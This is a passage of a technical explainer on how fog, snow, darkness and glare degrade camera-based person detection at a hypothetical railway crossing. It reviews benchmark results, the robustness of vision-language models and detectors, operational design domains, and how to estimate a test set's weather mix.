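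Headlights cause the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues write that a light source can be 100,000 times brighter than the dark areas near it, a wider range than most sensors can capture in one exposure. Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, it can't record any more light, so detail there is lost. Light also scatters from dust, scratches and the edge of the lens opening, and this flare covers neighbouring parts of the image. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the exposure from 5 to 40 milliseconds, a cyclist and a motorcyclist became easier to see at first, but then flare from the headlights behind them hid much of both. In their simulations, a sensor with an additional, much less sensitive detector in each pixel preserved some of the contrast otherwise lost to flare.

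### Snow hides some things and changes others

Falling snow adds bright spots and streaks that move from one image to the next. Snow or ice on the lens can block the view completely and may remain after the snowfall ends. Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, suggest camera covers and built-in heaters for weather that impairs the camera itself.

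Snow on the ground hides road markings. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) tested lane detectors on simulated German country roads. A lane point counted as correct if it was within five pixels of its true position. One detector trained on summer images scored 0.92 in summer but 0.04 on roads completely covered with snow. After training on winter images, it scored 0.75 on the covered roads, presumably because it could use the edges of the road and the standard lane width instead of the markings. Its accuracy in three dimensions was still only 0.28, compared with 0.94 in summer.

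Snow also changes the background. German country roads have white posts along the edges, which stand out against green verges. Two camera-based detectors trained on summer images could use these posts to locate the lanes in summer but scored zero in snow, where the posts were white on white. A person in dark clothes, however, can stand out more against snow. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate model for each condition in ACDC, their driving dataset, to assign every pixel to a class. The overlap between predicted and true areas for people was 78% in snow and 54% in fog. The images show different scenes, so not all of that gap is due to weather. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that fog is hardest on small objects because distant ones lose contrast and cover few pixels.

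In winter, hoods, scarves and thick coats also change the outline of people's heads and shoulders, and a detector trained on images from April to August has had few examples of those shapes to learn from.

### What happens inside the model

The early layers of a neural network contain small filters that respond to edges and simple patterns, and later layers combine those responses into features of parts and whole objects. A basic edge filter subtracts the brightness on one side of an edge from the brightness on the other. Fog multiplies this difference by the factor t from the fog formula, so the outline of the person at 50 metres produces 14% of the usual response. If the next step sets weak responses to zero, as it does in many networks, the outline can disappear. In the dark, photon noise can also produce responses where there is no edge.

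Losing small edges greatly reduces some networks' accuracy. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes but leaves texture intact. An older network kept 28% of its accuracy on the shuffled images and 80% on images with the texture smoothed away. This contradicts an influential earlier claim that such networks depend mainly on texture. Two networks with more modern training kept 62% and 65% on the shuffled images, and people kept 76%. These figures suggest that training affects how well a network copes with broken outlines, but they don't predict how much accuracy it would lose in bad weather, because shuffling an image doesn't reproduce the effects of fog.

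Bad conditions can also push features outside their training range. Many networks rescale each feature using an average and a spread recorded during training. Fog or darkness changes the feature values, so the old scale no longer fits. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a related failure. Training on a mixture of clean and degraded images left a network with recorded values that matched neither kind, and its responses collapsed on badly degraded images. Freezing the recorded values before the mixed training solved the problem. However, the size of such a shift isn't a reliable warning sign. In snow and low light, *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) found no significant relationship between how far an image's features had shifted and a measure of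 the model's uncertainty about the image.

A model can also rely on the background instead of the object. The best-known example is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made bad for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), to test whether explanations of its predictions would help people notice the fault. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn to detect snow instead of wolves, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models do so.

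Later evidence comes from CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) notes that CLIP models, which learn from pictures with captions, did significantly worse on the uncommon backgrounds. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a gap remained after replacing the background with grey, so the background can't be the only cause. A railway that suspects this fault in its detector could compare results for similar people on bare and snow-covered ground.

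### Lost information and unused information

Information is lost when it is missing from the image, for example because headlights saturated the pixels or snow covered the lens, and unused when it is in the image but the model hasn't learned to use it. Ma and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a theorem that no later processing can recover information lost when the camera recorded the image. Neither more training nor software that removes fog can bring it back. *Deep learning for dehazing* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers knew the exact distances in a hazy scene and still couldn't restore a distant colour chart once the haze was thick enough.

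If fog, darkness or snow has removed information from the image, the remedy is to record more of it with better lighting, a heated lens, a closer camera or another kind of sensor. If the information is there but the model doesn't use it, training on images of the condition is usually the remedy. There are three practical ways to tell which remedy is needed.

Showing the image to people who don't know the answer is a useful check. If they can find the person in it, the information is there. If they can't, the information may still be there, because a program may be able to use differences too faint for the human eye. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) compared people and models on pictures obscured by heavy artificial fog, with ten possible answers for each. People were right 69.9% of the time, a GPT model 51.6% and a Gemini model 79.3%. The human figure rests on only 3 to 11 answers per picture,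 but treating human performance as the upper limit would be unwise.

If a detector trained on foggy images does much better on them than one of the same design that wasn't, the second detector was leaving information unused. In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, Chaar and Weidl (2026) used the fog formula to add four densities of fog to real driving images. They trained one detector on the clear images and one on each density, then tested all five on every density.

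| Training images | Recall in clear air | Recall in very heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.363 | 0.076 |
| Light fog | 0.346 | 0.225 |
| Moderate fog | 0.307 | 0.242 |
| Heavy fog | 0.283 | 0.254 |
| Very heavy fog | 0.224 | 0.232 |

In very heavy fog, the recall of the detector trained on clear images fell by 0.287. The best of the other detectors recovered 0.178, so at least 62% of the loss came from failing to use information that was still in the image. The other 38% may be due to information the fog destroyed, or a better model might recover some of it. Much of that information is probably gone, because at the β of 0.12 used for very heavy fog, the formula reduces a difference of 100 brightness levels to less than one level beyond about 38 metres, and the test included objects up to 100 metres away. Real fog probably destroys more information than artificial fog, which fades the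 camera's noise along with the scene. In real fog, the contrast shrinks but the noise stays.

Training on real images of a condition also brings large gains. On ACDC, it raised one model's score from 45.7 to 68.7 in fog, from 25.0 to 59.2 at night and from 42.0 to 70.5 in snow. Weather and darkness account for only part of these gains, because the original model was trained on a different dataset, with other streets and another camera. A model trained only on ACDC's fog images scored 59.1 in snow, achieving about 60% of the gain that came from training on snow.

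*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that software that removes fog before detection added little stability once a detector had trained on fog. Such software can make information in an image easier to use, but a detector that already uses that information has less to gain.

A second sensor can show that the camera missed someone. Radar uses much longer wavelengths than light, so it passes through fog more easily. Yan and Bengtsson describe railway field tests in which radar detected more obstacles than cameras did, especially far away, although it sometimes merged two objects that were close together. Lidar is less dependable in bad weather because fog and snow scatter its laser light too. A second sensor can't show whether the person was visible in the camera image, so someone still has to examine the image from that moment.

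At the invented railway crossing, the detector missed 40 of the 100 people in the foggy test images. Suppose radar recorded where all 40 were, and people looking at the images without the radar data could find 25 of them. Training on foggy images might then raise recall from 60% to about 85%. The railway should not count on training to detect the other 15, and would need radar, better lighting or slower trains in fog.

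## How far accuracy falls on real images taken in bad conditions

Mahin and colleagues reported that a detector trained only on clear-day images can lose more than half its score at night but, in the same test, apparently none of it in fog. They trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 clear-day images of US roads from BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on 3,563 other clear-day images from BDD100K and on 3,134 images from ACDC of Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

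They measured the loss as a share of the clear-day score:

**drop = (clear-day mAP − bad-weather mAP) / clear-day mAP**

YOLO11m scored 0.682 on clear days, the best of the five detectors, but 0.317 at night, a drop of 54%. The study recorded a drop of zero for any detector that did better in bad weather than on clear days.

| Detector | Clear-day mAP | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night |
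|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

DETR's accuracy fell the most in fog, rain and darkness, but it was already a weak detector on clear days. The other four detectors' accuracy fell by 50% to 58% at night.

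The drops vary even more between kinds of object. Each range below covers all five detectors.

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in fog images | Objects in night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% | 2,134 | 2,000 |
| Person | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% | 238 | 829 |
| Truck | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% | 401 | 22 |
| Bus | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% | 23 | 57 |

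The overall score is an unweighted average of the four classes, so 57 buses and 22 trucks determine half of the night result. Averaging only cars and people gives a night drop of 27% to 39%, which is still large but well below the overall figures. This two-class average is a better guide for a system that mostly has to find people.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that mAP doesn't directly give the miss rate at the threshold in use, which is the number that matters most at the railway crossing. Mahin and colleagues also published recall. YOLO11m detected 55% of the people on clear days and 36% at night, so its miss rate rose from 45% to 64%.

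YOLO11m's confidence values did not reveal its poor performance in the dark. Its calibration error, the gap between a detector's stated confidence and the share of its boxes that are correct, was 0.021 on clear days and 0.014 at night, a slight improvement. The calculation includes only the boxes that the detector produces, so a person it misses altogether has no effect. A railway that checked only calibration would conclude that the detector worked well in the dark.

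### Why "no loss in fog" is weak evidence

Four of the five detectors lost essentially nothing in fog, but all five got worse at finding people. YOLO11m shows how the average hid this:

| Class | Clear-day mAP | Fog mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Person | 0.639 | 0.573 |
| Truck | 0.634 | 0.659 |
| Bus | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| Average | 0.682 | 0.688 |

The gain on buses cancelled the loss on people in the average. But the fog images contained only 23 buses. YOLO11m found 19 of them, and finding one more or one fewer would have changed its bus recall by over four percentage points. If its bus score had stayed at the clear-day level, the average would have dropped by about 2%.

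The two sets of images also differed in much more than the weather. The clear-day images came from the US and the foggy ones from Switzerland, with a different camera, different roads and different vehicles. The clear-day test images contain about 13 labelled objects each and the foggy ones about 6. Emptier scenes are probably easier, because fewer objects hide one another. Trucks make up 5% of the objects in the clear-day set and 14% in the foggy set, possibly because more of the foggy images came from main roads.

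The study has no score for the detectors on those Swiss roads in clear weather. If YOLO11m would have scored 0.75 there, its 0.688 in fog would be a drop of 8%, and the study would understate its losses in fog, rain, snow and darkness. If the Swiss images were harder for reasons unrelated to weather, the study would overstate those losses. Labelling the cars, buses, trucks and people in ACDC's clear-day recordings of the same routes would give a much better baseline.

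The label "fog" also doesn't indicate how thick the fog was. Chaar and Weidl's detector, also trained on clear images, lost most of its recall in very heavy artificial fog. That result is compatible with the zero loss on the Swiss images if most of the objects in them were close to the camera or the fog was thin. The zero therefore means only that average mAP did not fall on these 490 images, and the consistent loss of 9% to 13% on people is a reason to test further.

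### Changing one condition at a time

A cleaner comparison would change only the weather or the light, which is hard to arrange on real roads. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, came closer with VISTA, a simulator that uses recordings of real drives to redraw the view as the simulated car moves. They described each drive by five factors: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the others on the road were cars or animals.

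The models steer a car from camera images. In the main experiments, they were trained on drives in the country on dry summer days, then tested on drives that differed from these conditions in one, two or three factors. Each test lasted just under seven seconds, and the score reflects how well the car kept going without an error such as a collision or leaving the road.

| Change from training to test | Average drop in score |
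|---|---|
| Country to city | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Dry to moderate rain | 7% |
| Country to city and day to night | 29% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81% |

A city at night lowered accuracy by 29%, slightly less than either change alone and far less than the 62% the separate losses add up to, perhaps because street lighting makes edges visible again. A change of season together with nightfall lowered accuracy far more than nightfall alone. So an evaluator can't work out the score for snowy nights from separate scores for snow and night. The railway's list of four conditions leaves out foggy nights, and only images of foggy nights would show how well the detector works in them.

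The individual percentages are less certain than the finding that they aren't additive. The simulator starts from recordings, so a night test uses a different drive from the daytime test, and some of the loss may come from the road. Some of the extreme results look like effects of the training data. The loss from autumn to spring was 85%, but the autumn model the study describes had learned from a single recording. Mallak and Maalouf name the simulation and the coarse categories as limits. Steering is also a different task from finding people, because a car can follow the edge of a road in light that hides a pedestrian in a dark coat.

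### Do larger pretrained models remove the problem?

Mallak and Maalouf also tried models pretrained on much larger and more varied image collections. They froze each model, leaving its internal numbers unchanged, and used it to turn every camera image into a set of features. They then trained only a small steering network on those features. The best steering model without frozen features averaged 57% across the changed conditions. With frozen features, the average was 84% to 88%, depending on the pretrained model, and it stayed at 85% or higher even when three factors changed at once.

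This is a large improvement, likely because the model that supplied the steering network's features was trained on big collections that already contained night, snow and city streets. The condition was new only to the steering network.

But the gain was uneven. The best model, which used features from BLIP-2, scored 92% on country roads at night and 85% in a dry city at night, but only 61% in a dry city by day. Darkness seems unlikely to help that much, so the scores probably depend on the particular recordings as well as the named conditions. BLIP-2 was also slow, taking about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. DINO, the fastest of the three feature models, took about 40 milliseconds and averaged 84%.

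Wildlife cameras give a similar picture on real photographs. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, collected 12,642 animal images from three regions of Japan, about three quarters of them taken at night in infrared. To separate the effect of light from the effect of species, they ran one test on sika deer alone. A classifier trained on daytime colour images recognised 63% of the deer in night images, and one trained at night recognised 75% of the deer in daytime images. (In the driving simulator the harder direction was the opposite one, from night to day, so neither order is a general rule.)

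The researchers then trained models on two regions and tested them on the third, using four pretrained set-ups. Wakayama was the hardest region for all four, by 16 to 27 percentage points. The strongest model got 98% and 96% right in the other two regions and 80% in Wakayama. Better pretraining raised accuracy in every region but did not close the gap. Some wild boar and hares were also labelled as deer with a confidence of about 0.97 to 0.99, so sending only low-confidence images to a person would not have caught these errors.

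#### Models that answer questions about the road

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. Several studies in 2026 tested them on driving scenes, and in some of the results darkness did not appear to lower accuracy. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. All six scored higher on night images than on clear-day ones.

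| Model | Clear day | Night | Accuracy when the answer is yes | Accuracy when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 79% | 93% | 75% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 78% | 91% | 73% | 79% |
| InternVL3 8B | 83% | 86% | 86% | 67% |
| Moondream 2B | 37% | 80% | 76% | 47% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 69% | 80% | 44% | 86% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 68% | 76% | 68% | 66% |

Response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the image shows, can produce such a result. If "yes" were correct for 80% of the questions about night images and 35% of those about clear ones, a program that always answered "yes" would get those scores without using the images. Moondream's scores are close to that pattern, and it was much more accurate when the right answer was yes. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the models exploit this link between the scene and the expected answer, since actions such as slowing down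 or using headlights are usually right at night.

That can't be the whole explanation, because SmolVLM leaned strongly towards "no" and still did better at night. The night questions may simply have been easier. With only 17 night images and 24 clear ones, a few unusual scenes could also have shifted the scores.

In another test, Gangisetty and colleagues added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear images and asked the models the same questions again. The models changed 29% of their answers on average, from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma. There is no correct percentage, since many answers should stay the same when it snows. But a model that rarely changes its answer about driving in thick fog is unlikely to be using what the image shows about visibility.

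*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on data recorded in real fog, rain, sleet and snow. Each model received a camera image, along with lidar and radar readings drawn as pictures, and answered multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Choosing a cautious action | Identifying the risk | Judging whether a path is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 53% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8% | 68% | 72% |
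| Qwen3VL-32B | 99.8% | 60% | 79% |

A model that always recommended caution would presumably score very well in the first column. The other two columns require a model to identify the danger, and scores there are much lower. Gemini's scores may be somewhat inflated because Yan and colleagues used the same model to refine the labels and questions. All three models date from February 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

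Larger models weren't always better at identifying risks. Qwen3VL's score rose from 55% to 60% when its size increased from 8 to 32 billion parameters, but InternVL3's fell from 53% to 43% when its size increased from 8 to 38 billion.

ObsDriveBench has its own case of bad weather seeming to help. On questions about how well a sensor could observe a given object, GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather, 54% in sleet and 48% in snow. If it tends to choose "partly observable", it would gain whenever sleet made that the right answer more often. (The published breakdown by weather gives identical figures for two other models, which suggests a copying error, so small differences in it deserve little weight.)

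An evaluator can check for response bias with little extra work by reporting accuracy separately for each correct answer, as in the table of yes-or-no results, and by repeating the questions with a blank image. For a detector, the equivalent is to report false alarms alongside recall, because a detector that put a box on every shadow would find nearly everyone at night but also raise many false alarms.

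#### Plans that treat a hidden person as absent

Some newer driving models use a vision-language model to plan the car's path directly. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) tested three of these on recorded scenes with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian in the way. They made one version of each scene with artificial glare or lens dirt covering the hazard, and another with the same glare or dirt elsewhere in the image, at the same height and strength. If poor image quality were the problem, both versions should have disrupted the planned path.

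Only covering the hazard changed the models' planned driving. Two of the models kept their planned speed or increased it, as if the road were empty, and one of them had more collisions. The third slowed down when glare or dirt hid the hazard, but it collided more often in artificial fog. Guo and Song repeated the test with two of the models on real night recordings, and both had more collisions when the hazard was covered.

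The glare and dirt were artificial, but the fault would matter just as much if they were real. A large pretrained model may recognise a person in poor light better than a small detector does, but it still needs a way to distinguish a clear road from a part of the image where the road isn't visible.

### When a clear-day score predicts a bad-weather score

A team choosing between detectors usually has plenty of clear images and few foggy ones, so it would help if the detector with the best clear-day score were also the best in fog. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gave strong evidence that something like this often holds. It reports tests of more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks. Each model was scored on images like those it was trained on and again on shifted images, which differ from the training data. For many kinds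 of shift, plotting one score against the other gave points close to a straight line.

The line appears most clearly after a transformation called the probit, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It converts 50% to 0, 84% to 1, 97.7% to 2 and 99.9% to 3. Miller and colleagues offered a simple theory for the pattern. Suppose there are two classes, and the images of each scatter randomly around a typical image. A shift multiplies the difference between the typical images by α and the random scatter by γ, and also moves them in a random direction that has nothing to do with the model. For a linear classifier on data with many dimensions, then:

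**Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)**

If fog halved the difference between the classes and left the scatter unchanged, α/γ would be 0.5. A model with 97.7% accuracy on clear images would then score about 84% in fog, and one with 99.9% would score about 93%. Both would lose accuracy, but their ranking would stay the same. A straight line therefore shows only that the loss is predictable once someone has tested enough models in both conditions, not that the models are robust.

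Miller and colleagues measured how tightly the points fit a line with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit:

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| Artificial fog on small photographs | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| New wildlife cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| New wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| Artificial random noise on small photographs | 0.44 |

When Miller and colleagues replaced the original noise with noise that matched the pattern of variation in the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Photon noise in a dark image varies independently from pixel to pixel, so it is more like the original noise. Clear-day scores may therefore predict night scores less well than they predict fog scores, although the researchers did not test real night images separately.

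The clearest exception was a test in which models had to recognise tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from their training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. On wildlife camera images, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so two models with the same score on familiar cameras could score quite differently on new ones.

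Later work found cases where the relationship reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that improving the score on familiar data can lower the score on shifted data. A team that selects models by the familiar score will then miss the models that do best on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that one cause is noisy training data combined with features that are irrelevant to the answer.

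Results from 2026 are mixed, which fits this history. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), accuracy on ordinary images was usually the best predictor of accuracy on images altered by noise, brightness changes or pixellation, but it was a poor predictor when the classes changed. Bad weather doesn't change the classes, so it is closer to the first case. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined shifts in the source of the data and compared five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A model's accuracy on its worst group before the shift did not reliably predict its accuracy on its worst group afterwards.

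A better clear-day score is most informative about accuracy in bad weather when the candidates had the same training data and similar pretraining, their scores are far apart, and the weather changes the images only mildly. It is little help in choosing between two detectors at 97.0% and 97.5%. R² can be high across thousands of models, many of them poor, even when the original scores are a poor guide to how the best models rank under new conditions. For example, among 83 sensor models that scored above 0.95 on a random split, the higher scorers tended to do worse on new devices and people.

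Mahin and colleagues' comparison of five detectors is a small test of whether clear-day scores predict the ranking in real bad weather and at night. YOLO11m scored highest on clear days and had the highest average over the four bad conditions, so choosing by clear-day score would have picked the best detector on average. The order changed lower in the ranking, where YOLOv8n scored higher than Faster R-CNN on clear days, 0.60 to 0.56, but lower in rain, in snow and at night. YOLO11m and YOLOv8m differed slightly on clear days and were practically tied at night, at 0.32.

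## Listing the conditions of use and checking the test set against them

Before the railway can measure how well its detector works in fog, it has to decide what counts as fog and find out whether the test set contains any. An evaluator therefore starts by listing the conditions in which the system is meant to work and estimating how common each will be, then checks the test images against that list.

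### Writing the operational design domain in measurable terms

Engineers call the written statement of these conditions the operational design domain. The idea comes from automated driving, where the main standard is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). That standard grew partly out of PAS 1883, a British list of conditions that BSI published as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain* (2025), a free guide to applying the ISO standard.

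These documents provide a vocabulary and a format but no test procedures, so they don't help in deciding how many foggy images to collect or what score is good enough. The 2020 list is still useful because it gives units for most kinds of weather. The right-hand column below shows how the railway might adapt it.

| Attribute | Measure in the 2020 list | Possible bands for the crossing |
|---|---|---|
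| Fog | Visibility in metres, with no bands | None; thin (200–1,000 m); thick (under 200 m) |
| Light | Day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux, low light in between | Above 2,000 lux; 50–2,000; 1–50; below 1 |
| Rain | Light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above that | None; below 2.5 mm/h; above 2.5 |
| Falling snow | Light if visibility is over 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km | The same |
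| Snow on the ground | Present or absent | None; part of the ground; all of it |
| Sun | Height in degrees, and whether it is in front, behind or to one side | Below 15° and in front of the camera; anywhere else |
| Lens | Not listed | Under 5% of the picture blocked; 5–30%; more |

The list's middle band for light, low light, is very wide. It includes both a platform under 20-lux lamps and a road at dusk, yet the speed reductions Kidd and Spivey measured for a dummy in black changed greatly between 0 and 20 lux.

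"Fog" without a severity is even less precise. BSI measures fog by visibility, with the same 5% minimum contrast that airports use. A person 50 metres away then keeps about 85% of their contrast when visibility is 900 metres, but only 5% when it is 50 metres. A detector could easily find the person in the lighter fog and have almost no chance in the denser fog.

A vague entry also commits the owner to more than they may intend. ISO's draft standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) requires anyone who lists a general attribute to cover everything under it. The statement for a system that can handle only light rain must therefore specify "below 2.5 mm/h", and a railway that lists only "fog" commits itself to handling even the thickest fog.

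BSI's own example, from a vehicle trial in a London park, shows how hard it is to be precise about every condition. It allows rain up to 10 mm/h and wind up to 15 m/s, which anyone with instruments can check. But it allows snow on the ground in "small depths only", without giving a figure, and its weather section doesn't mention fog.

There is no obvious point at which to stop dividing conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), which uses automatic trains as its example, suggests continuing until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same for any sample in a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically, but it is still a sensible guide. For example, if recall differs greatly between visibilities of 300 and 900 metres, "thin fog" needs splitting.

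The ISO draft separates the operational design domain from the target operational domain, which is the real-world conditions the system may encounter once installed. The railway can leave fog with visibility below 50 metres out of its stated design domain, but a camera bolted to a post will still be exposed to it. The evaluator's list should include such conditions because the draft calls for tests inside the design domain's boundary, across it and outside it.

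### Estimating the deployment mix

The deployment mix is usually easier to estimate than it sounds, because meteorological services have recorded the weather for decades. For the crossing, the calculation has four steps:

1. Collect hourly records of visibility, precipitation and snow depth from the nearest weather station, for at least ten winters, because the amount of fog varies widely from year to year.
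2. Work out from the date, time and location whether the sun was up in each hour, and how high. A sunrise table is enough for day and night.
3. Multiply each hour by the number of people who usually cross at that time of day.
4. Add up the people in each condition and divide by the total.

The third step can change the answer considerably. Suppose the station records fog in 10% of winter hours, but in 30% of the hours between 6 and 9 in the morning. The other 21 hours of the day then average about 7%. If half of the people cross between 6 and 9, the share who cross in fog is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 7%, or nearly 19%, almost twice the share of foggy hours.

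Multiplying separate totals for weather and time of day is unsafe for the same reason. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a driving mix with 9% of the data at night and, separately, 25% on wet roads. Multiplying these gives 2.25% for wet nights, which is correct only if darkness and wet roads are independent. From the two totals alone, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues give the same warning in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) and recommend a sensitivity analysis when nobody knows how the factors are related. Hourly records avoid the problem because they show which conditions occurred together.

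The mix differs between sites and seasons even if the same people use the crossing. At 60° north, a late-December day lasts just under six hours, so commuters who use the crossing between 7 and 8 in the morning and between 5 and 6 in the evening always cross in the dark. In June they all cross in daylight. At 45° north, the December day lasts nearly nine hours, and some of the morning commuters will cross in daylight. The Zagreb record shows that fog is just as seasonal. An average over twelve months would hide both changes, so the railway should calculate at least a summer mix and a winter one.

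Records from the nearest weather station may also be misleading. BSI warns that ordinary weather reports need interpretation, since rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. A crossing beside a river may have fog when an airport on higher ground has none. A visibility sensor at the crossing would record this fog, but one winter gives little data, so the railway would have to combine the sensor's readings with the station's longer record.

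Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a way to do so. If y is the share that the evaluator expected, n₀ is the number of observations that this expectation is worth, and the condition occurred in k of n new observations, then:

**estimated share = (n₀ × y + k) / (n₀ + n)**

Suppose the station's record suggests fog in 8% of hours, and the sensor reports it in 60 of 400 (15%). If the evaluator gives the station's record the same weight as 50 hours of local data, the estimate is 14.2%. At 400 hours, it is 11.5%. Since nobody knows the right weight, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report the whole range instead of choosing one figure. The real uncertainty is wider still because their method assumes independent observations. Fog comes in spells, so 60 foggy hours could be only a dozen separate events.

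### Finding out what the test images show

To compare the test set with this mix, the evaluator needs to know the weather and light in every image. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) examined what existing driving datasets could offer for automated trucks and trams in cities. They report that the datasets rarely have annotations for exact environmental conditions and at best give a general indication.

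Some of the missing information can be recovered if the files include a time and a location. These give the sun's position almost exactly, as long as the camera's clock was right. Kroth and colleagues suggest looking up past weather in Open-Meteo, an online service, but they call the result a rough estimate because the service calculates it from models. The estimate may be good enough for snow on the ground, which lasts for days, but it is much less reliable for fog, which can clear between one image and the next.

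For everything else, someone has to look at the pictures. A vision-language model can do this faster than people can, but it makes mistakes, and it makes more of them in some conditions than in others. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, tested three small models on 800 frames from a northern European driving dataset whose makers had recorded the weather. There were 100 frames for each combination of weather and time of day. The best of the three in fog, Qwen3-VL-8B, labelled this share correctly:

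| Weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The model missed 91 of the 100 frames with light fog at night, even though it only had to answer "fog" and not judge how thick it was. The other two models missed 95 and 96. Anyone who relied on these tags to audit the test set would conclude that it had almost no frames with light fog at night, even if it had many.

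The model also labelled 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow. In 47 of those it reported a snow-covered road as well, so it was probably describing snow on the ground, while the dataset's label referred to the sky. Separate questions about falling snow and lying snow would remove much of this confusion. *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025) made a similar point, that a single word for the weather was often ambiguous because several could apply. The best weather tagger in that paper was right 76.7% of the time, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false tags, was only 37.5%. Such a gap is typical when a model does well on the most common label and badly on the rare ones that an audit is meant to find.

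Larger models and better instructions help models recognise driving conditions. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) asked models to recognise 232 kinds of road feature, weather and other conditions. GPT-4o found 40% of them when given a plain list of labels, and 73% when the researchers split the task among five specialised prompts with definitions and step-by-step instructions. Asking it to recheck its answers reduced the figure to 36%. The four models compared found between 32% and 77% of the weather conditions.

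Those weather figures come from 12 labels with ten images each, mostly taken in daylight. Each image had only one label, so the study could not count false tags on them. The models are also well behind current ones. Ünal and colleagues consider this accuracy suitable for offline audits in which people check the results, but not for a system that has to detect when it has reached its limits on the road. That seems fair, provided people check enough images to measure the error.

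Evaluators need to check images the tagger did not select as well as those it did. Suppose it marks 200 of 10,000 test images as foggy, and people who look at all 200 find fog in 150. They then check a random 500 of the other 9,800 and find fog in 3. That suggests the tagger missed about 59 foggy images, so it found 150 of roughly 209, or 72%. With only 3 found in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 170, so it would be worth checking more images. Evaluators should do this separately for day and night images, since a single error rate would have hidden most of what Yoo and colleagues found.

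### Comparing the two mixes

The conditions a dataset covers can vary greatly by task. The driving dataset BDD100K is known for its variety, and Sakaridis and colleagues note that about 40% of its images for object detection show night. But its 10,000 images for segmentation, in which every pixel has a label, include only 345 at night (about 3%), 765 in snow, 213 in rain and 23 in fog. A team that chose BDD100K for its night images and then tested a segmentation model would have less than a tenth of the share of night images it expected, and almost no fog.

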